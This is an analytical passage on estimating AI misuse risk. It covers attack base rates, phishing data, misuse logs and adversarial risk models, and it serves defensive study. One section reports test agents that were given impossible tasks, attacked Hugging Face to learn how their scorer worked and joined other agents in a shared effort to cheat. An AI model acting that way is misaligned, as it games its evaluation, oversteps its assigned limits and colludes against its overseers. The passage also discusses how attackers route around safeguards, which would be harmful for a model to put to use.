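For a state agency, it is most useful to estimate how many operations its staff can run. An intent rate per million people makes little sense here, because the agency already employs people to make attempts. Anthropic describes a China-based operator who compiled files on religious leaders across Asia, using Claude to do the work of a team of analysts. In a case like this, AI raises the number of attempts per actor but not the number of actors. It could also allow agencies that could never have afforded such a team to run these operations.

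Intent can be hard to establish even when investigators can read an actor's messages. Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Some of the researchers hid their location, and one asked Claude to keep the identity of the biological agents vague in progress reports. But they were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The same research could help with vaccines, and some of them had an ordinary reason to hide their location, because Anthropic does not offer its service where they work. Scientists may also not know what their work is for. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. Counting all five cases as weapons attempts would probably give too high an estimate, but excluding them all might miss a state programme.

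### Deriving a base rate for a rare attack

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out the reasoning behind an intent rate in unusual detail. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, and his scenario is a person or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. He asks how many people out of every million who are capable of this would spend at least a month on it in a given year. He uses four kinds of evidence:

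| Evidence | Attempts per million person-years |
|---|---|
| Past cases of people who sought biological weapons | About 0.01, for people with science or engineering degrees |
| Comparison with other rare violence, such as plots to kill US presidents | About 0.1 |
| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, and how often such people turn violent | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records | At most 0.01 to 100 for people with science or engineering degrees |

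The figure from past cases starts with a database of 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About half of these people seem to have had a science or engineering degree. A separate review found about two such graduates who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could. Undocumented cases might raise that count, but engineering a virus is a very particular choice, which would lower it. Righetti assumes that these effects roughly cancel out, so he counts two events in 30 years, or about two per 200 million person-years.

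The comparison with presidential assassination plots shows how much a base rate depends on the choice of population. Righetti uses a rate of about 32 plots per 400 million person-years. But Americans have lived roughly 19 billion person-years since 1945, so that rate only makes sense for a small part of the population. Across the whole population, 32 plots would be about 0.002 per million person-years, which is about fifty times lower. An analyst who borrows a base rate has to check that its population matches the one in the scenario.

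Righetti gives the historical comparisons more weight than the survey because he finds some of the survey answers unreasonably high and thinks respondents may have misread the question. His final estimates are 0.3 attempts per million person-years for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 for everyone else. His rate for the specialists is higher partly because they are more aware that the option exists, and partly because people are more likely to try something they expect to succeed at. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher.

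At the middle rate, a million newly capable graduates would make about one attempt every 33 years. Righetti's range for that rate runs from 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million graduates per year, so they might make one attempt in about three years or one in more than 300. He expects this uncertainty to be harder to reduce than the rest of the uncertainty in his model, though governments with access to secret information may do better.

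Public records also miss attempts. Police may stop a plot without publicising it, and a person who gives up after a few weeks may never be noticed. For ricin, a poison made from castor beans, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that the true number of people with the intent was above ten a year, more than 30 times the public rate. Their figure is an impression, but an estimate based only on public incidents could be far too low.

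Rates also change over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. A 30-year average would have been too low for the peak and too high for the quiet years. Publicity might cause a similar rise in interest in biological weapons, although COVID-19 does not appear to have made them more prominent for ISIS or al-Qaeda.

### Deciding what counts as an attempt

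Many people who start a difficult plan soon give up. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey that, of would-be attackers who put in a month of work, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. So 100 such people would make 100 attempts if an attempt is defined as a month of work, but eight if it is defined as a year.

Either definition is usable, as long as the probability of success is based on the same definition. Multiplying the 100 attempts by a success rate observed among people who had worked for a year would overstate the number of successes by a factor of about 12.

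AI can also raise the risk without changing anyone's intentions, by shortening the time an attacker has to persist. Suppose AI cuts the time needed for an attack from a year to three months. On Righetti's figures, four times as many of the people who start would last long enough to finish. But an AI system that helped only during the tenth month would make little difference, because more than nine in ten of them would already have stopped.

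### Why terrorists choose or avoid a weapon

Modern terrorists rely almost entirely on guns and bombs. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017), in *Choose Your Weapon*, used data on more than 350 groups to examine why some use one more than the other. They argue that a gun exposes the attacker to more risk than a bomb, so groups with few recruits tend to avoid guns. Guns are also more precise, and a group needs them to keep order in a territory. They found that a group's goals and resources both affected its choice, although militias and groups with ambitions beyond national borders did not fit the pattern.

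The study compares guns with bombs, so it can't provide a rate for biological or chemical weapons. But it does support treating weapon choice as dependent on a group's goals and resources, rather than assuming every group wants the deadliest weapon available.

Righetti collects more specific reasons why terrorists might not use pathogens. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and a bombing or an assassination may win more attention for less effort. A contagious disease could also kill the attackers' own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread through a population like an epidemic virus. Righetti reports no historical case of terrorists successfully using an infectious pathogen, which many people attribute to the difficulty of doing so. Lone attackers also usually choose simple plots.

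However, doomsday cults and some extreme environmentalists may want mass death for its own sake, and a lone attacker has fewer allies to protect. An attacker might also choose a pathogen because nobody has used one successfully before and the shock would be greater. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents before it turned to sarin, a nerve gas, so at least one group has wanted to use biological weapons but been unable to make them.

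AI affects some of these reasons much more than others. It may make a weapon less difficult to produce, but it does nothing to stop a contagious disease from killing the attackers' supporters. Suppose that, of 100 violent groups, 90 avoid pathogens because they don't want indiscriminate killing and ten avoid them only because of the difficulty. An AI system that removed the difficulty would add ten potential attackers. An analyst who assumed that difficulty was holding back all 100 would overestimate the increase tenfold, and one who assumed that terrorists simply aren't interested in pathogens would miss the ten. (The analyst must also allow for attackers who switch to another weapon or target.)

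### How AI changes the number of attempts

An AI system can only raise the attempt rate if people use it, or at least expect it to help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda identify four factors that make an attacker likely to adopt an AI tool:

- Cost: the tool makes an existing operation substantially cheaper, which matters most to criminals after money.
- Scale: it lets the attacker work faster or pursue many victims at once.
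- Ease of use: people with little technical skill can use it.
- Evasion of defences: attacks that use it are at least as likely to get past existing defences.

Lower costs and greater scale mainly increase the number of attempts each actor makes, while ease of use mainly increases the number of actors. Evasion makes attempts more likely to succeed, which may persuade more people to try.

Righetti includes this last effect in his scenario of an AI system that coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. He doubles the intent rate for graduates and for people without relevant degrees, and leaves it unchanged for specialists with doctorates. He reasons that a person facing a year of work for a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than one facing three months of work for a 20% chance. The doubling is a judgement that no experiment could ethically test,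 but so is leaving the rate unchanged. If AI makes ten times as many people capable and also doubles their willingness, attempts by capable people rise twentyfold, and an analyst who held willingness fixed would miss half of them.

AI could also lower the rate of attempts. If AI companies monitor their services and report suspicious users, some people may decide that an attempt is too risky. Others may ask an AI system about a plan, learn how hard it is and drop it. An analyst needs to consider these effects too, because leaving them out would bias the estimate of AI's influence upward.

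### Why phishing reports did not jump in 2023

Phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, looked like an obvious use for language models. Models can write them in large numbers, more cheaply than people can, and in fluent prose that might get past spam filters, and the attacker needs little skill. One might therefore have expected phishing to surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

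Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no sign of a notable increase in phishing. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center did not detect one in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a programme through which the company Freenom gave away internet domain names. The numbers then stayed roughly stable.

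This may be because writing the email was never the bottleneck. Phishers also need web addresses, servers and a way to use what they steal, and the sharp fall after the free addresses disappeared suggests that these mattered more. Criminals may also need time to adopt a new tool, in which case the increase would come later.

The security researcher Cormac Herley offered another explanation in 2012, when he argued that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but dealing with the people who reply takes time. A ridiculous story puts off sceptical people, who would probably back out before paying, and leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

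Suppose, again with invented figures, that a convincing email brings 1,000 replies and ten people eventually pay, while an absurd one brings 50 replies and eight people pay. If each reply takes two hours to handle, the scammer spends 200 hours per payment with the convincing email and 12.5 hours with the absurd one. A language model that turned the absurd email into a convincing one would make the scammer worse off. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore suggest that researchers who measure how convincing AI-written emails are may be testing the wrong skill.

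However, Herley's argument depends on human time being expensive. If an AI system could handle all the replies for almost nothing, the scammer would earn more from the convincing email and its ten payments. For this kind of fraud, the ability to hold long conversations with many victims at once may matter more than the ability to write the first message.

The phishing counts are also a weak test of whether criminals were using AI. The FBI's figures only include attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a better email may be harder to notice. Other changes can also hide AI's effect. If the loss of free web addresses cut attacks from 100,000 to 70,000, and AI then raised that number by 20%, an analyst would see 84,000 attacks and might conclude that AI had no effect.

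Newer evidence indicates that AI can help with more than writing phishing emails. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's September report used AI to choose and register web addresses, set up the servers that sent its phishing emails, send the emails and check which victims had fallen for them. These tasks make up much of the work that may have been the bottleneck in 2023. But this was a capable espionage group with chosen targets, so we can infer little from its methods about the volume of ordinary phishing.

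### What observed misuse shows about attackers

AI companies can see how some attackers use their models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account's activity was matched to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behaviour. About 69% of the accounts sought help developing attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network.

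The researchers also gave each account a risk score. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They say better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skills using Claude in live operations. Use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6% between the two halves, but this figure covers only what the banned accounts asked for, so it doesn't show whether phishing itself rose or fell.

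Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They may well be right, but the rising share of high scores doesn't establish it. They analysed only the accounts banned by the company that had enough detail. The share of high-risk accounts in that group could have risen because there were more of them, because there were fewer low-risk ones, or because investigators had become better at documenting serious cases.

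Counting accounts can overstate or understate the number of actors. Anthropic's September report describes two linked Iranian units that operated 16 accounts between them, and a single account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers.

An analyst also can't use the risk score as an estimate of intent or expected harm. The score adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, whereas the risk equation multiplies its factors, so the risk is zero if nobody intends to make an attempt. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they want to notice an inexperienced user who produces a dangerous program by accident. That is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate.

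Anthropic's September report is better evidence about what attackers want than about how many there are. The company says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Using the report to estimate the share of misusers who are spies would probably give far too high a figure.

### What logs and incident reports leave out

Even a complete list of banned accounts would omit many attackers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates AI companies' usage logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI. But a company can't log the use of an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. If an attacker divides the work among several companies' models, each company sees only fragments, which may look harmless on their own. The companies also decide what to publish, and have commercial reasons to share some findings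 and withhold others.

These gaps can make a trend misleading. Suppose 100 criminals use a company's model, and the company introduces stricter safeguards. Sixty switch to an open-weight model, which 20 new criminals also start using. The company's logs now show 40 attackers instead of 100, while the true number has risen to 120. The logs would also understate the attempt rate most for the attackers who hide best.

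Incident reports have different gaps. According to the same essay, the US Department of Justice found that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. An analyst could divide the reported number by 0.15 to estimate the total, but only if that percentage applies to the crime in question and stays constant. If it rose to 20%, reports would increase by a third even if the number of crimes stayed the same. Investigators may also not be able to tell from the traces of an attack whether the attacker used AI.

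A study of discussions on criminal forums from January to July 2025 found that users were generally sceptical about AI's usefulness for cyberattacks. According to the essay, this finding is probably out of date. Forum users are also often uninformed, and skilled attackers rarely discuss their methods there.

With so many gaps, an analyst should use several sources and record what each one would miss. Better detection at one company is unlikely to explain a simultaneous rise in police reports, insurance claims and company logs, but it is a much more plausible explanation if only the logs rise. Failed and abandoned attempts count toward the attempt rate, but they will still be missing from most of these records.

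### When the actor is an AI system

When an AI system is the threat actor, its motive is a tendency it learned in training. During reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful results, and it may learn to pursue the reward in ways they did not intend. There is no historical base rate for this behavior, and comparisons with human criminals help little because an AI agent does not need money or political change.

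A case from July 2026 shows how unfamiliar such a motive can be. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, some of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the agents' shared effort to cheat.

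The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about their score, not to extort money or do damage. An analyst who listed only the usual motives of hackers would not have predicted this. An AI agent might attack anyone whose information or resources seem useful for its task, even if the task is ordinary.

METR based its conclusion about motive on a large body of evidence, including the written reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs. But its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reported that METR had earlier called for investigations of incidents like this to cover such questions, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

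The incident does not translate directly into an attempt rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is about 58% of the agents in contact, but at most a few per cent of all the agents launched. Neither figure would apply to agents doing office work, which rarely face an impossible hacking task alongside hundreds of other agents.

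A more useful approach is to divide the rate into three parts: the number of agent runs in a year, the share that meet conditions likely to provoke the behaviour, and the chance that an agent in those conditions attempts it. To use invented figures, if one in 10,000 of 10 million yearly runs met the conditions and agents made an attempt in 1% of those, there would be ten attempts a year. Developers can count the runs and search their records for the conditions. They can estimate the chance of an attempt by recreating those conditions in tests, although an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

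The analyst also can't assume that agents act independently. Human attackers usually act for separate reasons, but copies of one model share learned tendencies and can influence one another. Of 533 agents communicating during the main period of the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. An average of ten attempts a year could therefore mean several quiet years followed by hundreds of attempts in a weekend.

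The rate may also change whenever the developer trains a new model. Retraining could remove the tendency, strengthen it, or change the conditions that trigger it. A year without incidents would be some evidence about the model in use that year, but much weaker evidence about its successor.

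## Modelling attackers who choose and adapt

Engineers estimate how often a system will fail by comparing the loads it will face with the loads it can bear. Paté-Cornell explains in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) that their evidence includes operating records, data on similar parts elsewhere, and tests such as shaking a model building on a table that imitates an earthquake. Strengthening a building reduces the damage earthquakes do to it without making an earthquake more likely to hit the weaker building next door.

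When one target becomes better defended, human attackers may well move to a neighbouring one. Adaptive attackers compare targets and methods, and may choose differently when defences change. A fixed attack probability can therefore mislead, because it describes the choices attackers made under the old conditions. Releasing an AI model creates the same problem as building a new defence, because it also changes attackers' options.

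### Hardening one of two targets

Suppose a gang can attack either of two companies that hold equally valuable data, and an attack on either has a 40% chance of success. A government agency pays for better security at the first company, which cuts the chance there to 10%. If the gang still picks a company at random, its average chance of success falls to 25%. But if it notices the new security and attacks the second company, its chance is still 40%, so the agency has made the first company much safer without reducing the overall risk to the two companies.

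If the agency could instead use the money to bring both companies down to 25%, the gang would face 25% whichever company it attacked. An analyst who assumed each company would always receive half of the attacks would rate the two plans as equally good.

Some attackers won't switch. A spy who wants one company's designs has no use for the other company's data, so the new security cuts that spy's chance of success from 40% to 10%. Other attackers may not notice the change. If 60% of gangs switch and the rest choose between the two companies at random, the average success rate is 34%. Switching can also leave attackers worse off, since a gang's expected takings would halve if the second company's data were worth half as much. An analyst who assumed that switching always cancels out a defence would therefore undervalue security.

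### Switching to an unconventional attack

AI can also make attackers switch methods by improving one of their options. Suppose a violent group can choose a conventional attack, which succeeds 60% of the time, or an unconventional one, which costs the same but succeeds 1% of the time. If the group wants the highest expected value, it will choose the unconventional attack only if it values a successful unconventional attack more than 60 times as highly as a successful conventional one. If an AI system raises the 1% to 5%, the required ratio falls to 12.

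Groups that value the unconventional attack less than 12 times as highly as the conventional one will stick with the conventional one. Those above 60 had already chosen the unconventional attack and will now succeed more often. Only groups between 12 and 60 will switch, so the analyst needs to know how many there are.

Suppose that of 1,000 groups, 990 are below 12, eight are between 12 and 60, and two are above 60. If each group makes one attempt, the number of unconventional attempts rises from two to ten, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.02 to 0.5. An analyst would predict 0.1 successes if they assumed that no group would switch, and 50 if they assumed that every group would.

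The eight groups that switch also stop making conventional attacks, which would have produced 4.8 successes. With the AI's help, they can expect 0.4 unconventional successes, and the two groups that had already chosen that method can expect 0.08 more than before. Total harm therefore rises only if an unconventional success does more than ten times as much damage as a conventional one, which is plausible for an engineered epidemic but much less so for a crude chemical attack. Either way, an estimate of marginal risk should subtract the harm from conventional attacks that no longer happen.

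The ratios also depend on cost. If an unconventional attempt costs as much as ten conventional ones, a group with a fixed budget gives up ten conventional attempts to make one, and the required ratios become 600 and 120. An AI system that made unconventional attacks cheaper could therefore cause groups to switch to them, even if it didn't make them more likely to succeed.

### The dispute over terrorism risk analysis

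Risk analysts argued over this problem long before current AI systems existed. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, American agencies often used the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the resulting damage. This formula has essentially the same form as multiplying an attempt rate by a success rate and the harm per success.

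Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that methods based on this formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. One difficulty is that the factors may be correlated. Suppose a warehouse has guards on half of all days, and thieves strike only when the guards are away. Each unguarded day has a 10% chance of an attack, and an attack would succeed 80% of the time. An attack on a guarded day would always fail. An analyst who averaged each factor over all days would multiply a 5% chance of attack by a 40% chance of success and get a 2% daily chance of a successful theft. The true figure is 4%, because the thieves choose the days when they are likely to succeed.

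The same year, the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, published a review of the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. The department had used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents, and experts had supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions. The review committee called it a "fundamental problem" to represent those decisions only as random variables, as one would for a natural disaster. It said the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action should be an output of the analysis, not an input.

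The committee expanded on this in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same National Academies review. In the department's model, the probability that terrorists would choose an attack did not depend on how much damage the attack could do. The model also allowed for several attacks in a row, although the committee thought the first would change every assumption behind the estimates for the next. The committee also found mathematical errors and unanimously recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. The department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later versions.

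Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended using probabilities estimated by experts. They accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences and that game theory could help. But they regarded expected consequences as a useful first indicator of risk, and argued that all probabilities, whether for terrorism or engineered systems, depend on what the analyst currently knows. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when judging how likely an attack is.

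Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers can react to the estimate itself. Suppose a government ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. A terrorist who learns the ranking might avoid the top two because the government will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem too difficult. The terrorist then chooses the third, so the ranking turns out wrong because the terrorist learned it. Another terrorist might trust the government's judgement about which attack would work best and choose the one ranked first, which would make almost any ranking prove correct.

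Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers may know things that the analyst does not. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack:

| | Success rate of attack A | Success rate of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

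Attack B is easier than attack A for both groups. Its overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers make almost all the attempts. A defender who saw only the first row would strengthen the defences against attack A. If this pushes attackers from A to B, each group's success rate will roughly double. Someone studying AI misuse could make the same mistake with incident records that do not separate skilled users from unskilled ones.

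In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer Ezell's point about intelligence analysts by saying that nobody can base an estimate on knowledge they don't have, which seems right. They are less convincing when they dismiss expert judgement of political and military events as slightly less useful than random guessing, because their own approach also needs someone to judge what attackers might know. The formula remains a reasonable way to add up the harm once an analyst has worked out what attackers will do under a given set of defences, but it can't predict what they will do when those defences change.

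The argument did not quickly settle which methods the government should use. According to *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, a National Research Council committee reported in 2010 that it had found no departmental method for analysing terrorism risk that was yet adequate to support decisions.

### Attackers who research their options

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who investigates before choosing. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without any defence, either would kill a million people. The defender can focus on one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or prepare for both, which cuts each to 200,000.

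If the attacker can't learn any more, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will use B if it will (a 60% chance) and otherwise try A, which succeeds 30% of the time. On these figures, concentrating on B leaves 180,000 expected deaths, while preparing for both leaves 144,000.

A defender who does not know what the attacker can learn may prefer a robust choice, the one whose worst case is least bad. If the attacker might be able to investigate neither attack, only B, or both, preparing for both attacks leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths, while concentrating on B could leave 342,000.

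Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, because the attacker will give up if neither would work. This does reduce the chance of an attempt from 100% to 72%, but every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack before any defence rises from 60% to 72%. An AI system that helped people check whether their plans would work could have the same effect, so fewer attempts would not necessarily mean less harm.

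### Game theory and worst-case models

Game theory treats attacker and defender as players whose results depend on each other's choices. Its standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. In the case of the two companies, suppose the agency has one security team, which cuts the gang's chance of success from 40% to 10% wherever it is working. If the team always stays at the first company, the gang will attack the second. If the agency instead splits the team's time equally and unpredictably between the companies, the gang has a 25% chance at either. When the gang also chooses its target at random, neither side can gain by changing only its own plan, so this is an equilibrium.

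To find an equilibrium, the analyst needs to know each side's options, how it values the possible outcomes and how likely it thinks they are. The standard theory also requires common knowledge, meaning that both sides know these things, know that the other knows them, and so on. Some versions allow players to have private goals, but the players must still share beliefs about what those goals might be. Terrorists and spies have good reasons to hide such information.

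Banks, Gallego and colleagues add in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) that people often don't behave as game theory prescribes, and that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them. They don't think any of these objections is decisive.

The National Research Council's committee suggested a game-theoretic model and two simpler alternatives. The first alternative keeps the event tree but lets the terrorist choose the branch with the most expected damage, while the other events remain random. In the second, the government makes visible investments in defence, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack available, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The analyst needs the limits on both sides' resources and an estimate of the damage for each combination of choices.

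This three-stage model assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. If the attacker wants something else, such as publicity, the actual damage will probably be lower than the model predicts. The model is therefore useful for planning defences but a poor forecast of expected harm. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers. It is fairly cheap and can reveal options that the defenders have overlooked, but it doesn't show them how to divide their budget.

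### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as a response to the weaknesses of both game theory and ordinary risk analysis. The analyst takes the defender's side and models the attacker's decision, but treats the attacker's goals and beliefs as uncertain. The basic procedure is:

1. List the options of the defender and the attacker.
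2. Choose one defence, and set out the possible values and beliefs of an attacker who faces it, with a probability for each.
3. Draw one set of values and beliefs at random, and work out which option would look best to that attacker.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an attack looks best is the estimated probability that the attacker chooses it.
5. Calculate the expected loss, using the defender's own estimates of success and harm.
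6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each defence, and choose the one with the lowest expected loss, including its cost.

Models should keep the attacker's beliefs separate from the defender's, because attackers choose based on their perceived chance of success, while the damage depends on their actual chance.

In an invented example, the group is again choosing between a conventional and an unconventional attack. The analyst thinks that AI has raised the unconventional attack's chance of success to 5%, but that the group might believe it is 1%, 5% or 20%. The analyst is also unsure how highly the group values a success with the unconventional attack. Three possible beliefs and three possible values give nine cases. Each cell in the table shows the group's choice and the probability of that case, assuming beliefs and values are independent.

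| Value of an unconventional success | Group believes 1% (50% likely) | Group believes 5% (30% likely) | Group believes 20% (20% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a conventional one (80% likely) | Conventional, 40% | Conventional, 24% | Unconventional, 16% |
| 20 times (15% likely) | Conventional, 7.5% | Unconventional, 4.5% | Unconventional, 3% |
| 100 times (5% likely) | Unconventional, 2.5% | Unconventional, 1.5% | Unconventional, 1% |

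The cases in which a group attempts an unconventional attack add up to 28.5%. Since the true chance of success is 5%, the probability of a successful unconventional attack is about 1.4%. More than half of the 28.5% comes from one case, in which a group with only a mild preference for the unconventional attack greatly overestimates its chances. If groups that believe their chance of success is 20% learned that it was 5%, the total would fall to 12.5%.

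The analyst may also be wrong about how the attacker decides. Some attackers may copy a recent attack instead of comparing their options. Others may try to anticipate the defender's response, change their plan, and then anticipate the response to the new plan. Banks and colleagues say people rarely go beyond two levels of this reasoning, except in highly structured games such as chess. An analyst can include all these ways of deciding in the model and give each a probability.

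This method is also well suited to cyberattacks. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), the defender installs preventive controls, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack, and the defender then recovers from any damage.

The method replaces one guess about the attack probability with several guesses about the attacker's mind. The analyst must also assume a mathematical form for the attacker's preferences, as *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) shows. But a group's goals probably change more slowly than its methods, so when a new AI model or defence appears, the analyst can keep the estimates of those goals and work out the group's new choice. Other experts can also see which guess matters most, as with the overconfident groups in the table.

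### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what the analyst has to know about attackers:

| Method | Information about attackers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | How often they have attacked each target, and how often they succeeded | They will keep making the same choices |
| Worst-case model | Their options and resources, and the damage each attack would do | They want to do the most damage |
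| Game theory | Their options, values and beliefs | Both sides share this knowledge and reason well |
| Adversarial risk analysis | A range of possible values and beliefs, with probabilities | The range includes the real attacker |

A fixed probability is often good enough when the attackers' tools and the defences are stable, or when attackers can't see the defences or have no good alternative. Someone who sends the same phishing email to a million addresses doesn't compare the recipients' security first. Past fraud data also includes the effects of attackers switching between options under the conditions at the time.

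When attackers might switch, an analyst can start by calculating the results if none do and if all do. For the two companies, these figures are 25% and 40%. If the agency would make the same decision at either figure, it doesn't need a more detailed model. Brown and Cox similarly note that information has no value if it can't change a decision. The National Research Council's committee also warned against models more detailed than the data can support, a warning that applies equally to elaborate models of attackers.

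### Modelling choice in AI misuse

Some recent work on AI misuse includes parts of this approach. Murray and colleagues compare attacks on small and large victims in their cyber models. This captures one important choice, the choice of target, because a ransomware gang that gains the skills to attack large companies may stop attacking small ones.

However, each of the nine scenarios has its own model, with a static mapping from an AI system's test scores to the risk. Experts can allow for switching when they estimate the number of attackers, but adding an attacker to one scenario does not automatically remove it from another. Suppose 100 gangs attack small companies, and AI leads 30 of them to switch to large ones. If an analyst adds 30 gangs to the large-company scenario but leaves 100 in the small-company one, the total rises to 130 even though there are no new gangs. Adding up the harm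 from the two scenarios would then overstate the total.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models the obstacles an AI company puts in an attacker's way. Red teamers act as misusers and try to get dangerous help from a protected model, and the company uses their results to estimate how much effort real misusers would need. An "uplift model" then compares the expected damage when people have no AI assistant, an unprotected one or a protected one. This is much more informative than a capability score because it accounts for some people giving up when the effort is too great.

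Attackers may also have other models to choose from. Suppose safeguards raise the effort needed to get a dangerous answer from one hour to 30 days, but an open-weight model can provide an equally good answer after five days' work. Attackers who know about the open-weight model will use it, so the safeguards add only about five days of effort. An analyst who assumed the full 30 days would overestimate how many attackers gave up. The safeguards would deter more attackers if the open-weight model gave worse answers, or if attackers did not know about it.

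### Deterrence and attribution

Deterrence means discouraging an attempt by making it look unlikely to succeed or likely to bring punishment. It has no equivalent in engineering, because equipment doesn't choose whether to fail. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders can sometimes reduce a threat by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. But if a gang is choosing between two companies and only one has good security, advertising that security may send the gang to the other, where its chance of success is, say, 40%. If the security were kept secret, the gang would have to choose at random, and its chance of success would fall to 25%.

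Attackers weigh the risk of punishment against what they expect to gain. Suppose a fraudster has a 6% chance of stealing $1 million, for an expected gain of $60,000, and considers being caught as bad as losing $2 million. The fraud looks worthwhile if the chance of being caught is 2%, an expected loss of $40,000, but not if it is 4%, an expected loss of $80,000. If AI then doubles the fraudster's chance of success, the expected gain rises to $120,000 and the fraud looks worthwhile even with a 4% chance of being caught. An analyst who left out deterrence would assume the fraudster was going to try anyway, and so would miss the extra attempt that AI caused.

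The threat of punishment depends on attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. AI could make attribution harder if it let an attacker work without accomplices, who might talk to the police. It could also make attribution easier, because an AI company may have records of the attacker's requests, unless the attacker used an open-weight model.

The risk of being identified does not deter all attackers. A state agency may care strongly about being able to deny an operation, while a terrorist group may want the credit. A criminal may live in a country that won't extradite them even if investigators name them. The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent pursuing a high test score, although its operators can monitor it and shut it down. Analysts should therefore estimate the deterrent effect of being identified separately for each kind of actor.

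### Attackers who misjudge their chances

An attacker's decision depends on how likely success seems, and AI can change that perception without changing the real chance. Suppose a model gives confident but useless advice about the unconventional attack. The real chance of success stays at 1%, but 100 groups come to believe it is 20% and abandon their conventional attacks. On average, one of them would succeed, whereas 60 would have succeeded with conventional attacks. Total harm would fall unless an unconventional success did more than 60 times as much damage as a conventional one. Unconventional attempts would still rise sharply, which an analyst could mistake for proof that AI had made such attacks easier.

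Other groups may underestimate what AI can do for them. Even if a new model raises the chance of success to 5%, a group that still believes it is 1% won't switch. A widely reported success could change many groups' beliefs at once. Attackers who understand the trend may also wait for a better model or for a target to lower its guard. In both cases, the number of attempts could stay low for some time after the capability appears and then rise suddenly. An analyst who saw no change in the first year might wrongly conclude that the model had no effect on attackers' choices.

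## Estimating the practical obstacles to a completed attack

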